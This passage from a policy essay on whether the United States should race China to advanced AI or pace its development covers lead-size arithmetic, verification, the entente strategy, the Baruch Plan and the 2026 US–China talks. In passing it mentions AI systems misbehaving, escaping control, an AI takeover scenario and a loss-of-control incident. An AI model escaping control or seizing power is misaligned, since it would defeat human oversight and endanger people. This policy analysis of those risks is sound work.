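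Some Americans have the same suspicion about China. Allies of the tech industry criticized Senator Bernie Sanders for inviting two Chinese scholars to a panel on the "existential threat" from AI. The head of the advocacy group American Edge Project wrote that Beijing, unable to out-build the United States, was trying to "talk us into handcuffing ourselves". *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) reported both reactions, along with experts' view that China was not meaningfully driving American opposition to AI.

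There is also some evidence that Beijing is bargaining. Trump and Xi were due to meet on September 24, with AI expected on the agenda, and a government that expects to negotiate has reason to complain loudly about the measures it wants removed. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that, from Beijing's perspective, the obvious question is what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to computing power. A government that had already decided never to slow down would have less reason to care about the terms of cooperation.

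Distrust and bargaining explain these responses better than indifference does. But Amodei's proposal combined a slowdown with new restrictions on China, so Beijing's rejection does not show how it would respond to a slowdown alone. A better test would be for the United States to offer to slow down for a fixed period, with some proof that it had slowed and no new restrictions on China. If Beijing refused that too, its refusal would be much harder to attribute to distrust.

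### Is China racing to AGI?

The claim that China would not slow down sounds most alarming if China is sprinting for AGI, and several researchers doubt that it is. Rendall, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had made a similar judgment in 2025, as had Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the paper on which Transformer based much of its history of the race narrative. All are critics of racing and draw on much of the same evidence, so their agreement counts for less than agreement among three unconnected groups would.

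A Rhodium Group study of the AI industry reached a compatible conclusion, describing China as "competing on a different axis" by focusing on putting AI to use. But it attributed this focus partly to American export controls. Chinese leaders who cannot get enough chips to lead at the frontier may settle for deployment without having decided that AGI is unimportant or too dangerous. If so, they might start racing once they had the chips.

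Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress that China is "running several different AI races" at once. He expects the winner to be whoever best turns AI into broad economic and social gains, but he still thinks the frontier matters, since he also supports export controls and more American data centers. His view fits the evidence better than treating China as either racing or not racing, because Beijing's plans can concentrate on deployment while companies like DeepSeek pursue AGI for their own reasons.

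If China is not sprinting, advocates of racing may well be right that it would continue at its present pace after an American slowdown. But at an ordinary commercial pace, it would take longer to overtake the United States than if it had made AGI a national priority. Advocates, including Aschenbrenner, sometimes reply that Beijing will eventually recognize the importance of AGI. But Rendall and colleagues think American racing might provoke a Chinese race that has not yet started, so the United States should avoid giving Beijing a reason to begin.

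### How likely would Beijing have to be to match?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be warranted if a rival is certain to race, but they call such certainty implausible. They are probably right, but advocates of racing do not need certainty. The expected-value model can show how likely China would have to be to match an American slowdown for that slowdown to be worth trying.

Keep v at 0.4, and suppose that Chinese development is as dangerous as American racing (a = c = 0.10). The three possible outcomes are then:

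| | Chance that America leads (L) | Danger of an American lead (a) | Danger of a Chinese lead (c) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| America races | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.846 |
| America paces and Beijing matches it | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.893 |
| America paces and Beijing does not | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.714 |

If p is the chance that Beijing matches, pacing is better when

0.893p + 0.714(1 − p) > 0.846

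which means that p has to be at least about 74 percent. The threshold is high because pacing gains only 0.047 if it works and loses 0.132 if it fails. So on these figures a 30 percent chance that Beijing would carry on is enough to justify racing, whatever Beijing's reasons for carrying on.

This also limits how reassuring evidence that Chinese leaders are worried should be. Suppose an American official is 80 percent sure that they fear catastrophe, and assumes that an indifferent Beijing would never match American restraint. Fearful leaders would then have to match it 92 percent of the time for the overall chance to reach 74 percent. That is a demanding requirement, given everything else that could keep a fearful government racing.

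The threshold depends heavily on two of the invented figures. If the person choosing values a safe Chinese-led world at 0.7 instead of 0.4, pacing is the better choice only if China is at least 51 percent likely to match it, and above about 0.89 pacing is better even if China is certain not to. The second figure is America's chance of leading after an unmatched slowdown. If that fell only to 0.8, a 23 percent chance of a match would be enough. ChinaTalk found that Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, which is a reason to expect the smaller loss.

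Beijing's reason for refusing to slow down matters most when the United States tries to change its mind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country can influence whether its rival races. If Beijing was racing out of fear of domination, proof that American labs had slowed could make it more likely to slow down too. If Beijing was indifferent to the risk, it would see the slowdown as a good time to catch up.

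Verification would also limit the damage if the United States slowed and China did not. Suppose that inspections soon revealed this, and the United States went back to racing with its chance of leading reduced to 0.8. That outcome would be worth 0.792 instead of 0.714, and the required chance of China matching the slowdown would fall from 74 percent to about 53 percent. This calculation doesn't depend on Beijing being fearful, so verification would be worthwhile even if the United States had no idea what Chinese leaders thought.

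Mutual inspection would be hard. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is difficult to count, which would hamper American inspectors in China as much as Chinese ones in America, though they also suggest that AI itself might one day help monitor arms control agreements. *Racing to the Precipice* presents a model in which teams that learn how close their rivals are often take more risks. Inspectors who confirmed that a lab had slowed down might therefore do some harm if they also revealed exactly how good its best model was. But Armstrong and colleagues recognized that secrecy makes trust and agreements harder to build. They suggested reducing enmity by sharing discoveries, joining projects together and agreeing on common aims.

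Some groundwork exists for an agreement to prevent loss of control. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in a Tsinghua University collection on AI in China and the United States, report that their research center and Brookings have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since 2019, and that each has published three reports on the meaning of AI terms. Shared definitions would help, because such an agreement is hard to check if the two sides mean different things by "loss of control".

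Chip controls both strengthen and weaken the case for pacing. They could keep America's chance of leading (L) high if Beijing refused to slow down, so pacing would be justified at a lower chance of a match. But Chinese officials cite the controls as proof that the slowdown is a trick, so the controls probably also make a match less likely. If controls kept L at 0.8 after a Chinese refusal, pacing would be worth trying even if they cut the chance of a match to 25 percent.

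## How a lead over China is supposed to buy time for safety

Even if Beijing refused to match an American slowdown, the United States could still slow down while it stayed ahead. On this view, a country whose best models are six months ahead can spend up to six months on safety before its rival catches up. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes extending the American lead over China partly for this reason.

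In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by the amount of the lead that American companies hold over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). If they slow by more, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead", as quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Amodei therefore wanted the largest possible lead, to give democracies "breathing room". He had already told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down was "absolutely correct", though he was also looking for a way to limit the risks.

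Amodei thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have learned little from them. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believed that an extra year or two of that work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. AI systems may end up doing much of the research, but *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that it would still matter how much time they had.

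### How large the lead is

In May 2026, Anthropic called for a lead of 12 to 24 months and described the current lead as "at least several months". Most measurements since then fall between about three and seven months.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May it reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The gap was eight points on the index, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Seven months earlier, Epoch had put the lag at around three months. The leading open-weight models are now Chinese, so the lag is a reasonable stand-in for the gap between the US and China, though it misses any better models that Chinese labs keep private.

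*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, compares models on 70 short cyber tasks and on long simulated attacks against computer networks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On the simulated attacks it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute concluded that the gap between leading open-weight models and the frontier was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

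In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave the newest estimate of the cyber gap, a slightly larger six to seven months. It is based on GLM-5.3, the successor to the model AISI tested. The two organizations used different tests, so the larger figure does not show that the gap grew over the summer. But AISI had warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

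All of these figures measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The follower may need more or less time than that to reach the leader's current position. In June, yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index he used, while the best closed model scored 60.

The real lead may also be longer than public benchmarks suggest. *How far behind are open models?* compares them with private benchmarks and estimates that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch dates models by their public release, but American companies often use their best models internally for months before that, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead for this reason. Six months is a reasonable round number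 for the arithmetic, though the true lead could plausibly be four or nine.

### How long six months lasts

Suppose that both countries now advance at the same speed, and count progress in months at that speed. Let L be the lead, s the speed at which American labs move after slowing down, and r the speed of the Chinese labs, both as fractions of the old speed. The gap closes by r − s each month, so the lead lasts

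T = L/(r − s)

If American labs drop to half speed and Chinese labs keep their pace, a six-month lead lasts 6/(1 − 0.5) = 12 months. In that year the American labs make what would normally be six months of progress, so the slowdown gains six months for safety.

The time gained is T(1 − s), or L(1 − s)/(r − s). When the rival moves at the leader's normal speed (r = 1), this equals L, however much the leader slows down. With a six-month lead, a complete halt would use up the lead in six months and a 10 percent slowdown would use it up in five years, but both would gain six months. Amodei could therefore state his limit without saying how sharply companies should slow down.

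The next table shows how many months China would take to catch up if American labs ran at half speed. The time gained is half of each figure.

| American lead | China keeps its pace | China slows by 10% | China slows by 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 | 10 | 16 |
| 6 months | 12 | 15 | 24 |
| 12 months | 24 | 30 | 48 |
| 24 months | 48 | 60 | 96 |

A small change in China's speed has a large effect on how long the lead lasts, because the lead shrinks only by the difference between the two sides' speeds. If Chinese labs also dropped to half speed, the lead would never run out.

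By Amodei's own rule, the present lead is too small to provide the extra year or two he wants. If China kept its pace, that would require a lead of 12 to 24 months, the same range as in Anthropic's paper. With a six-month lead and American labs at half speed, the United States would gain a year only if China slowed by a quarter, and two years only if China slowed by three-eighths.

Nobody knows how much safety a given number of months would provide. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, offers an example with invented numbers, in which AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at virtually everything, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Careful regulation lowers the chance to around 40 percent while America stays ahead of China. If those numbers were right, the time would be extremely valuable, but the remaining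 danger would be enormous.

### Who gets to spend the lead

The United States as a whole holds the lead over China, but individual companies decide how fast to build. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate progress at the frontier. Each is therefore the other's closest rival. If one were a month ahead and it alone slowed to half speed, the other would catch up in two months, while China would still be far behind.

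A national lead gives an individual company very little slack unless American frontier companies slow down together. Amodei recognized this problem. The second step of his plan asks companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and he noted that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. AI Futures Project suggests rules that would bind every American company at once. One would require companies to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish. Another would let them use AI in their own AI research only if the model had finished training about nine months earlier. Either rule would slow all American frontier companies, so none would have to fall behind another by being careful.

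### Spending it once and trying to earn more

A country that uses up its lead early has none left for a later emergency. AI Futures Project argues that slowing down is most useful late, when the systems are more dangerous but also capable enough to help with safety research. A fixed cap on research computing gains most of its time before that point. So there is some reason to wait, but serious accidents could come first.

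The same months also give defenders time to repair their software, and AISI calls this preparation time. If American labs ran at half speed for four months and Chinese labs did not slow down, a six-month head start for defenders would shrink to four months.

A bigger lead gives American labs more room to slow down, but if they get it by speeding up, they also reach each level of capability sooner. Suppose they sped up until they were moving 25 percent faster than Chinese labs. After two years they would have added six months to their lead, but they would also have reached their new level of capability six months early. Slowing down for those six months would only bring them back to their original schedule. The one benefit would be that the slow period came later, when AI Futures Project thinks it is worth more. Qian notes that proposals for widening the gap include pushing American AI forward,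 including through AI that improves itself. Yet self-improving AI was one of the two developments that convinced Amodei to ask for a slower pace.

Slowing China down adds to the lead without bringing dangerous American systems any closer. But the chip controls and action against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) that Amodei and Anthropic recommend would take time. According to The Indian Express, Amodei hoped to widen the lead over the next three to five years but feared a far more dangerous swarm of agents within 6 to 12 months. If he is right about both, the United States will have to meet that danger with roughly the lead it has now.

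Theft or copying could also erase that lead, so Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls it "functionally illusory" unless companies protect their models. Companies have had some success against distillation. ChinaTalk reports early evidence from Anthropic that its new defenses cut the data distillers harvested by 90 to 99 percent, though Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them. Hiding a model's reasoning does little to protect its coding skill, because customers can still see the model's actions and Chinese labs can train on those. Slowing down would use up part of the lead, but Parrack thinks it would give companies time to secure their systems against spies.

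### Would a wider lead make Washington more careful?

Anthropic's main reply is that a close race would be worse, because it would discourage both companies and governments from being careful. There is some evidence for this in American politics. Lawfare quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying that America should beat China by out-innovating it, not by burdening developers with European-style rules. The leader of a trade organization said a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation was important in the race against China.

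But the United States was ahead when they said this. Kumari reports that Trump also said in September that America was ahead of China, and gave that as a reason to keep going. In Washington, several people told Qian that stricter controls on China would make them more comfortable with slowing down, but none could say how large the lead would have to be. Qian thinks the answer depends more on anxiety than on measurements, since people kept saying China was catching up during a year when tests consistently showed it behind. If no lead ever feels large enough, the need to get ahead first will always be a reason not to slow down.

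However, the lead has persuaded some people to be careful. Alberto thought the West could follow Amodei's plan without losing its dominance, because China was too far behind. So a wide lead probably makes caution easier to defend, but advocates of racing for the sake of safety should say in advance how large the lead must be before they would start using it for safety. Otherwise there is little reason to believe that a longer lead would mean more time for safety.

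Some caution may also slow a company less than the arithmetic suggests. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months in 2026. A company that avoided such failures by working more slowly might lose little or no ground.

### Does the rule need an indifferent Beijing?

Amodei's limit assumes that Chinese labs are "unpaced" and keep advancing. The formula includes how fast they move but not why. If Beijing is cautious enough to slow its labs even a little, the limit loosens considerably, whether or not Beijing has agreed to match America. With a six-month lead, the United States gains seven and a half months if Chinese labs slow by 10 percent, and a year if they slow by 25 percent.

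An indifferent Beijing, on the other hand, might want to keep up its pace but be unable to. The arithmetic assumed that China's speed doesn't depend on America's, which is doubtful because Chinese labs learn so much from American models. *America First* points out a tension between two claims that sometimes come from the same people, that China copies American models and that China would overtake America if America slowed down. The essay concludes that American restraint might be nearly enough to slow both countries, but it calls this speculation.

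Estimates based on computing power suggest a larger lead. In the calculation behind ChinaTalk's estimates, the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, enough for a lead of about 13 months if China could not copy. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. Parrack starts from smaller ratios, nine to one between the two countries and about 3.5 to one between a leading lab on each side. He estimates that the American lab could do research about 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart if both had equally capable models.

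If Parrack is right and Chinese labs had only their own research to rely on, an American lab at half speed would move about as fast as a Chinese one, and the lead would hardly shrink. But Chinese labs would keep learning from American models already on the market, at least for a while, and the 1.9 figure is a rough estimate that depends on chip controls holding. The actual outcome would probably fall somewhere between that first case and the one in which China's speed does not change at all.

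AI Futures Project proposes a policy that the United States could follow without knowing what Chinese leaders believe about the risk. The United States would first assume that China does not regulate adequately, and set its limit on risk at the level it could reach alone. It would tighten the limit if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China sped up. American officials would need good measurements of what Chinese labs can build and how quickly they are improving, which they can collect without knowing what Chinese leaders believe.

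## Assuming Beijing indifferent now and cooperative later

The United States can adjust its pace to China's without knowing what Chinese leaders think. The entente strategy depends on what they think, because it ends with Beijing choosing to cooperate.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies share AI's benefits with any country that supports its strategy of promoting democracy. The coalition would grow until its worst adversaries were isolated and would do better to "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits". Corr (2025), in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, quotes the passage and endorses the plan. Amodei compared his offer to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, also drew on Eisenhower's speech to argue that the United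 States and its allies should use a lead in AI to promote global security.

In May 2026, Anthropic applied the idea to safety, arguing that talks with Beijing would go best if America had a large lead. In its optimistic scenario for 2028, the lead gives Washington leverage to win Beijing's cooperation on AI governance, military rivalry and trade. Anthropic did not explain how the leverage would work. It did not ask anyone to postpone talks, and said it supported safety discussions with Chinese experts whenever they were possible.

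Amodei's 2024 bargain asked adversaries to stop competing, not to agree on safety. A government could accept or refuse it without ever having heard of loss of control. A problem arises when advocates expect the same bargain to make China careful.

### What an indifferent government would sign

Suppose Beijing is deciding whether to accept limits on its AI labs. It accepts if

B + wR > K

R is how much Beijing thinks the limits would reduce the danger from AI, and w is the weight it gives that danger, from 0 to 1. B is everything else it would gain, such as technology, trade or relief from pressure. K is what it would lose, mainly the chance to catch up with the United States.

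If w is zero, wR is zero however dangerous AI is. Safety then gives Beijing no reason to sign, so it signs only if B is larger than K. Advocates therefore cannot hold both that Beijing gives the risk no weight and that it will later join out of shared concern. If they expect it to join for some other reason, they need to name that reason.

The other meanings of indifference don't create the same problem. Leaders who don't believe in the danger think R is zero, and they could change their minds. Leaders who refuse to slow down because they fear American domination have a high K, which a believable American promise might lower. Carelessness at Chinese labs doesn't by itself show whether the government would sign.

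Countries sometimes limit weapons without a shared fear of an accident. In 1922 Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to limit their battleships, partly to save money and partly to hold one another back. An indifferent Beijing might accept a slowdown for similar reasons, since American labs would have to slow down too. But the 1922 treaty allowed Japan only three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and the United States each. Japan resented the ratio and left the treaty system in 1936. A slowdown that preserved an American lead in AI could cause the same resentment.

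### Paying for cooperation

The simplest way to make B larger than K is to pay Beijing. This doesn't require Beijing to fear catastrophe, but it assumes that Beijing wants what AI can provide more than it wants to compete.

The terms in Amodei's version may be too demanding for Beijing to accept. Corr wants the benefits to depend on Beijing ending its aggression toward Taiwan and other neighbors. Corr then expects AI to defeat Chinese censorship until the Chinese people achieve democratic reforms. A government whose first aim is to keep the Party in power would see that as a very large loss. Beijing would find an offer that required only safety limits much easier to accept.

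China is also making its own offer. In November 2025 Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that would make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. Asia Times (2026) reported that by July 2026 China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South. Amodei's plan depends on isolating the holdouts, which is harder if they can supply everyone else with good, cheap models.

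Washington could bargain for some cooperation now, since Chinese labs want advanced chips and the two governments are already negotiating tariff cuts. But Amodei would be least willing to offer chips, because the American lead depends on withholding them. Beijing has also shown little interest in the chips Washington does allow. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips it could buy with a license, because it was trying to build its own (reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

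A larger lead would help here. A country far ahead could offer finished products, such as new medicines, that would not reveal how to build AI. Offering access to the models would be riskier, since Chinese labs could train on their outputs. Atoms for Peace had a similar weakness. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States.

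The leading country also has to be willing to share. Trump told reporters in September, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If leading countries behave this way, a growing lead would give America more to offer but make it less interested in sharing.

### Forcing it

Amodei's bargain included a threat, since adversaries would accept it partly to avoid fighting a stronger opponent. Coercion requires Beijing to fear American power and believe that Washington would use it. It works equally well whether or not Beijing worries about AI risk.

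In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that if every democracy stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He saw no way to convince them to stop without a meaningful enforcement mechanism, which he did not think existed. He proposed denying them chips instead, which would slow them without their consent. He expected them to continue because of the technology's economic and military value, so his pessimism did not depend on their being indifferent to the risk.

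Bessent, who credited the American lead for Beijing's interest in guardrails, also doubted that there would be talks if China were leading, Lawder reported. When new talks were planned for September, Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted them because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times. Each side has an obvious reason to say that the other came to the talks from weakness, and neither claim is good evidence about what a longer lead would do.

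A forced agreement would also last only as long as the pressure. Beijing would keep trying to escape that pressure, and the Chinese commentators in the Asia Times article expected that more American controls would push their companies toward self-sufficiency. An indifferent government that caught up would have no reason to keep the limits.

### Changing minds with evidence

Evidence of danger could raise R, Beijing's estimate of how much the limits would help, but only if its leaders doubt the risk rather than accept it and give it no weight.

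American labs are likely to see dangerous behavior first if they are even a few months ahead, and they can tell China about it. The Center for American Progress quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a security research center at Georgetown University, calling this "a huge way to influence China". She considered the Hugging Face attack the most visceral evidence so far of what losing control could look like. The Center for American Progress recommended that American officials open the September talks with a technical briefing on the attack and take questions.

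Chinese leaders who already expect an uncontrollable AI to come from an American lab might wrongly conclude from that evidence that only American companies need restraint. Evidence about a Chinese model would be more persuasive, but a wider American lead would delay it, because Chinese labs would reach the dangerous capabilities later.

A commenter on the blog post *On the Adolescence of Technology*, which discusses Amodei's January essay, asked how likely it was that Amodei had not yet found the evidence that would cause China to stop. Nobody has shown what evidence would be enough. The July attack did not stop the United States from building more capable systems, so it would be strange to expect a report of it to stop China.

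Sharing solutions may be easier than sharing warnings. The Center for American Progress wants both countries to publish their research on alignment and on controlling models. It thinks the United States might benefit even if China published nothing in return, because Chinese developers could use the methods in their open models. A lab that cared little about catastrophe might still adopt a method that made its product more reliable, as long as it was cheap.

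### Checking instead of trusting

With verification, it might not matter whether Beijing is sincere. The Center for American Progress makes a similar point about opening talks, which it thinks require both governments to have self-interest and an understanding of the risk, but not mutual trust.

Inspections do not remove the need for a motive, however. Suppose inspectors catch cheating with probability d, and Beijing loses B if they do. A government that complies gets B + wR − K. One that cheats avoids K but gives up the safety that its own restraint would have brought, and it keeps B only if nobody catches it, so it can expect (1 − d)B. Complying is better when

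dB + wR > K

The next table uses invented figures, with K at 10 and R at 20. It gives the smallest reward that would keep Beijing honest.

| Weight Beijing gives the risk (w) | Inspectors always catch cheating | They catch it half the time | They catch it one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Beijing is indifferent to the risk, an agreement with weak inspections requires enormous rewards or penalties. If Beijing cares even a little, the required reward falls by half, whatever the level of inspection. Good inspections make an agreement with an indifferent government possible, but only if the United States also offers rewards or threatens penalties.

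An American lead gives inspectors time to catch cheating. If both countries agreed to run at half speed and China secretly continued at full speed, it would gain half a month on the United States every month. If inspectors needed six months to notice, a six-month lead would shrink to three. With a lead of the present size, the United States could stay ahead after one such failure, provided Chinese labs could not also steal or copy the leader's work. A 24-month lead would allow for much slower inspectors, but Washington does not need one that long to begin an agreement.

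### If Beijing already cares

Waiting for a larger lead could be a mistake if Chinese leaders are already worried about the risk. As they fall further behind, they have more to fear from American power and may be less willing to accept an agreement that keeps them behind.

Part of K is the chance that China would catch up multiplied by the value it places on catching up. With a short lead, the chance might be 50 percent and the value 20, so China's expected loss from stopping would be 10. With a long lead, the chance might fall to 10 percent, but if being so far behind raised the value to 100, the expected loss would still be 10. Advocates of leverage expect the chance to fall faster than the value rises, and critics expect the reverse, but nobody has measured either.

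Critics of the entente strategy have also asked what would happen if the United States raced ahead and then learned that it could not safely build anything more powerful. It would need China to stop at once, after years of trying to get far enough ahead to dictate terms. Beijing would have to decide whether the warning was genuine or a trick to protect the American lead. An agreement might be easier to reach before either country needed it urgently.

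The reply is that a rival will not accept limits while it thinks it can win, so America must first make winning look hopeless. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, has described a similar problem. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he said that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates talks on cooperation.

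The reply has limited historical support. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union began in 1969, when the Soviets had roughly matched the American force of long-range missiles, and produced an agreement in 1972. Both sides could accept a freeze because it left neither clearly inferior. The agreement did not stop them from putting more warheads on each missile, so parity did not end the competition.

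In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to a Singapore newspaper, the freelance policy adviser Falcucci wrote that Amodei had mentioned those talks in his September essay. Falcucci thought Amodei's arguments for export controls might be sound, but that calling China a "grave danger" while proposing cooperation traded room to negotiate for leverage. Falcucci suggested emphasizing what both countries could lose, and cited a study in which describing adversaries negatively made the public more resistant to cooperation, while acknowledging that it did not examine political leaders.

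The United States could seek an agreement now while keeping its chip controls, so it would still have its leverage if the talks failed. The choice would be harder if Beijing demanded the removal of the controls as a condition, because Washington could not easily recover the lead it gave up. That risk is a reason to be careful about concessions, but only a weak reason to delay talks.

### The Baruch Plan

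The United States offered to share control of atomic technology in 1946, while it still had a monopoly. That June, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic work, beginning with the mines, and would inspect every country. The authority would punish violators, and no country could use its Security Council veto to protect itself. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had.

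Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months, then discuss controls. He also refused to give up the veto. American forces tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll that July, during the negotiations. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

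Under the plan, Moscow would have had to bear K, in the earlier inequality, first and trust the United States to deliver B later. Had the plan failed halfway, the Americans would have had bombs and the knowledge to build them, while the Soviets would have had inspectors in their mines and no bomb. Stalin could have refused those terms without being indifferent to nuclear war. He had already ordered a crash program, and his spies had given him good reason to think it would succeed.

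An AI agreement offered from a large lead would raise the same question of who moves first. Amodei also asked for more in 2024 than Baruch had, since adversaries would have to give up competing with democracies altogether.

The comparison has serious weaknesses. An AI system might escape from the country that built it, as a bomb would not, so Beijing has a reason Stalin lacked to accept limits. Baruch could offer few civilian benefits, while advanced AI might offer many. The United States had only a handful of bombs in 1946 and did not threaten to use them to force agreement. Some historians also doubt that Washington made the offer in good faith, because Baruch would not compromise on the veto. The failure shows that a monopoly was not enough to win consent on those terms, but better terms might have done better, with or without a monopoly.

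### The talks of 2026

The United States and China began testing part of this assumption in 2026, when the United States led by months. In May they agreed to hold a formal dialogue on AI. *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (South China Morning Post, 2026) reported that both worried about terrorists and criminals misusing the technology. Either government could want a dialogue for that reason without fearing loss of control of AI.

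Before the September meetings, according to the Center for American Progress, Chinese state television published two conditions for AI talks: Washington should distinguish real security threats from technological competition, and prove that any rules applied equally to its own companies. Washington could meet the second condition without giving up any of its lead.

After Xi's visit to Washington in late September, the United States and China announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a separate dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The leaders did not agree to slow down. Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress, CBS News reported.

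Trump also claimed that the United States led by at least a year and perhaps two, far more than most measurements show. If he believed that, he thought the country already had the lead that Anthropic wanted for 2028, and he used it as a reason not to cooperate more closely. The leverage claim assumes that a leading country will use its advantage for safety, and Trump's remarks are evidence against that assumption.

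The incident channel needs a lot of work before it can be useful. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He suggested that one trigger might be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. McGuire thought the summit's modest results might be close to the most the relationship could support, but he still saw value in talks that helped each government understand the risks.

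Bessent described the next steps in a speech on November 10. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He did not mention any limit on development. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he also did not say whether the incident channel was operating.

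On November 16 the Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterward they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control".

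No written statement released after the talks included the military agreement, according to VOA. The agreement therefore has no published definition of a "major" action and no way to check compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments clearly defined which decisions people must make. A person who approves whatever the machine recommends would technically satisfy the agreement as Bessent described it.

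Trump also said that he and Xi both wanted AI regulation, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that week, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, VOA reported.

Beijing gives up very little under these agreements (K in the inequality is close to zero), so an indifferent government would sign them as readily as a frightened one. The agreements do show that some cooperation is possible without a 12-month lead, and that Beijing will still talk while Washington tightens its chip controls. It is still unknown whether Beijing would accept limits on its labs.

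The incident channel could provide better evidence if it starts working. Warning Washington that a Chinese model had escaped control would embarrass the Party and reveal something about China's labs to a rival. A government indifferent to the danger would have little reason to send such a warning unless it expected Washington to find out anyway.

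## When the main danger comes from American systems

On the public record, the episodes that most resembled a loss of control happened at American companies. If the incident channel between Washington and Beijing had existed in the summer of 2026, the United States would have had more to report through it than China. Advocates of racing usually present American AI as the safer alternative to Chinese AI, but rushing to build American systems first may be a bad way to avoid a catastrophe if those systems are likely to cause one.

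The leading country builds each more capable generation of AI systems before anyone else, so it is the first to face any new dangers they bring. A careless Chinese lab can't cause an accident with systems that capable until it catches up or steals a model.

### What American agents did in 2026

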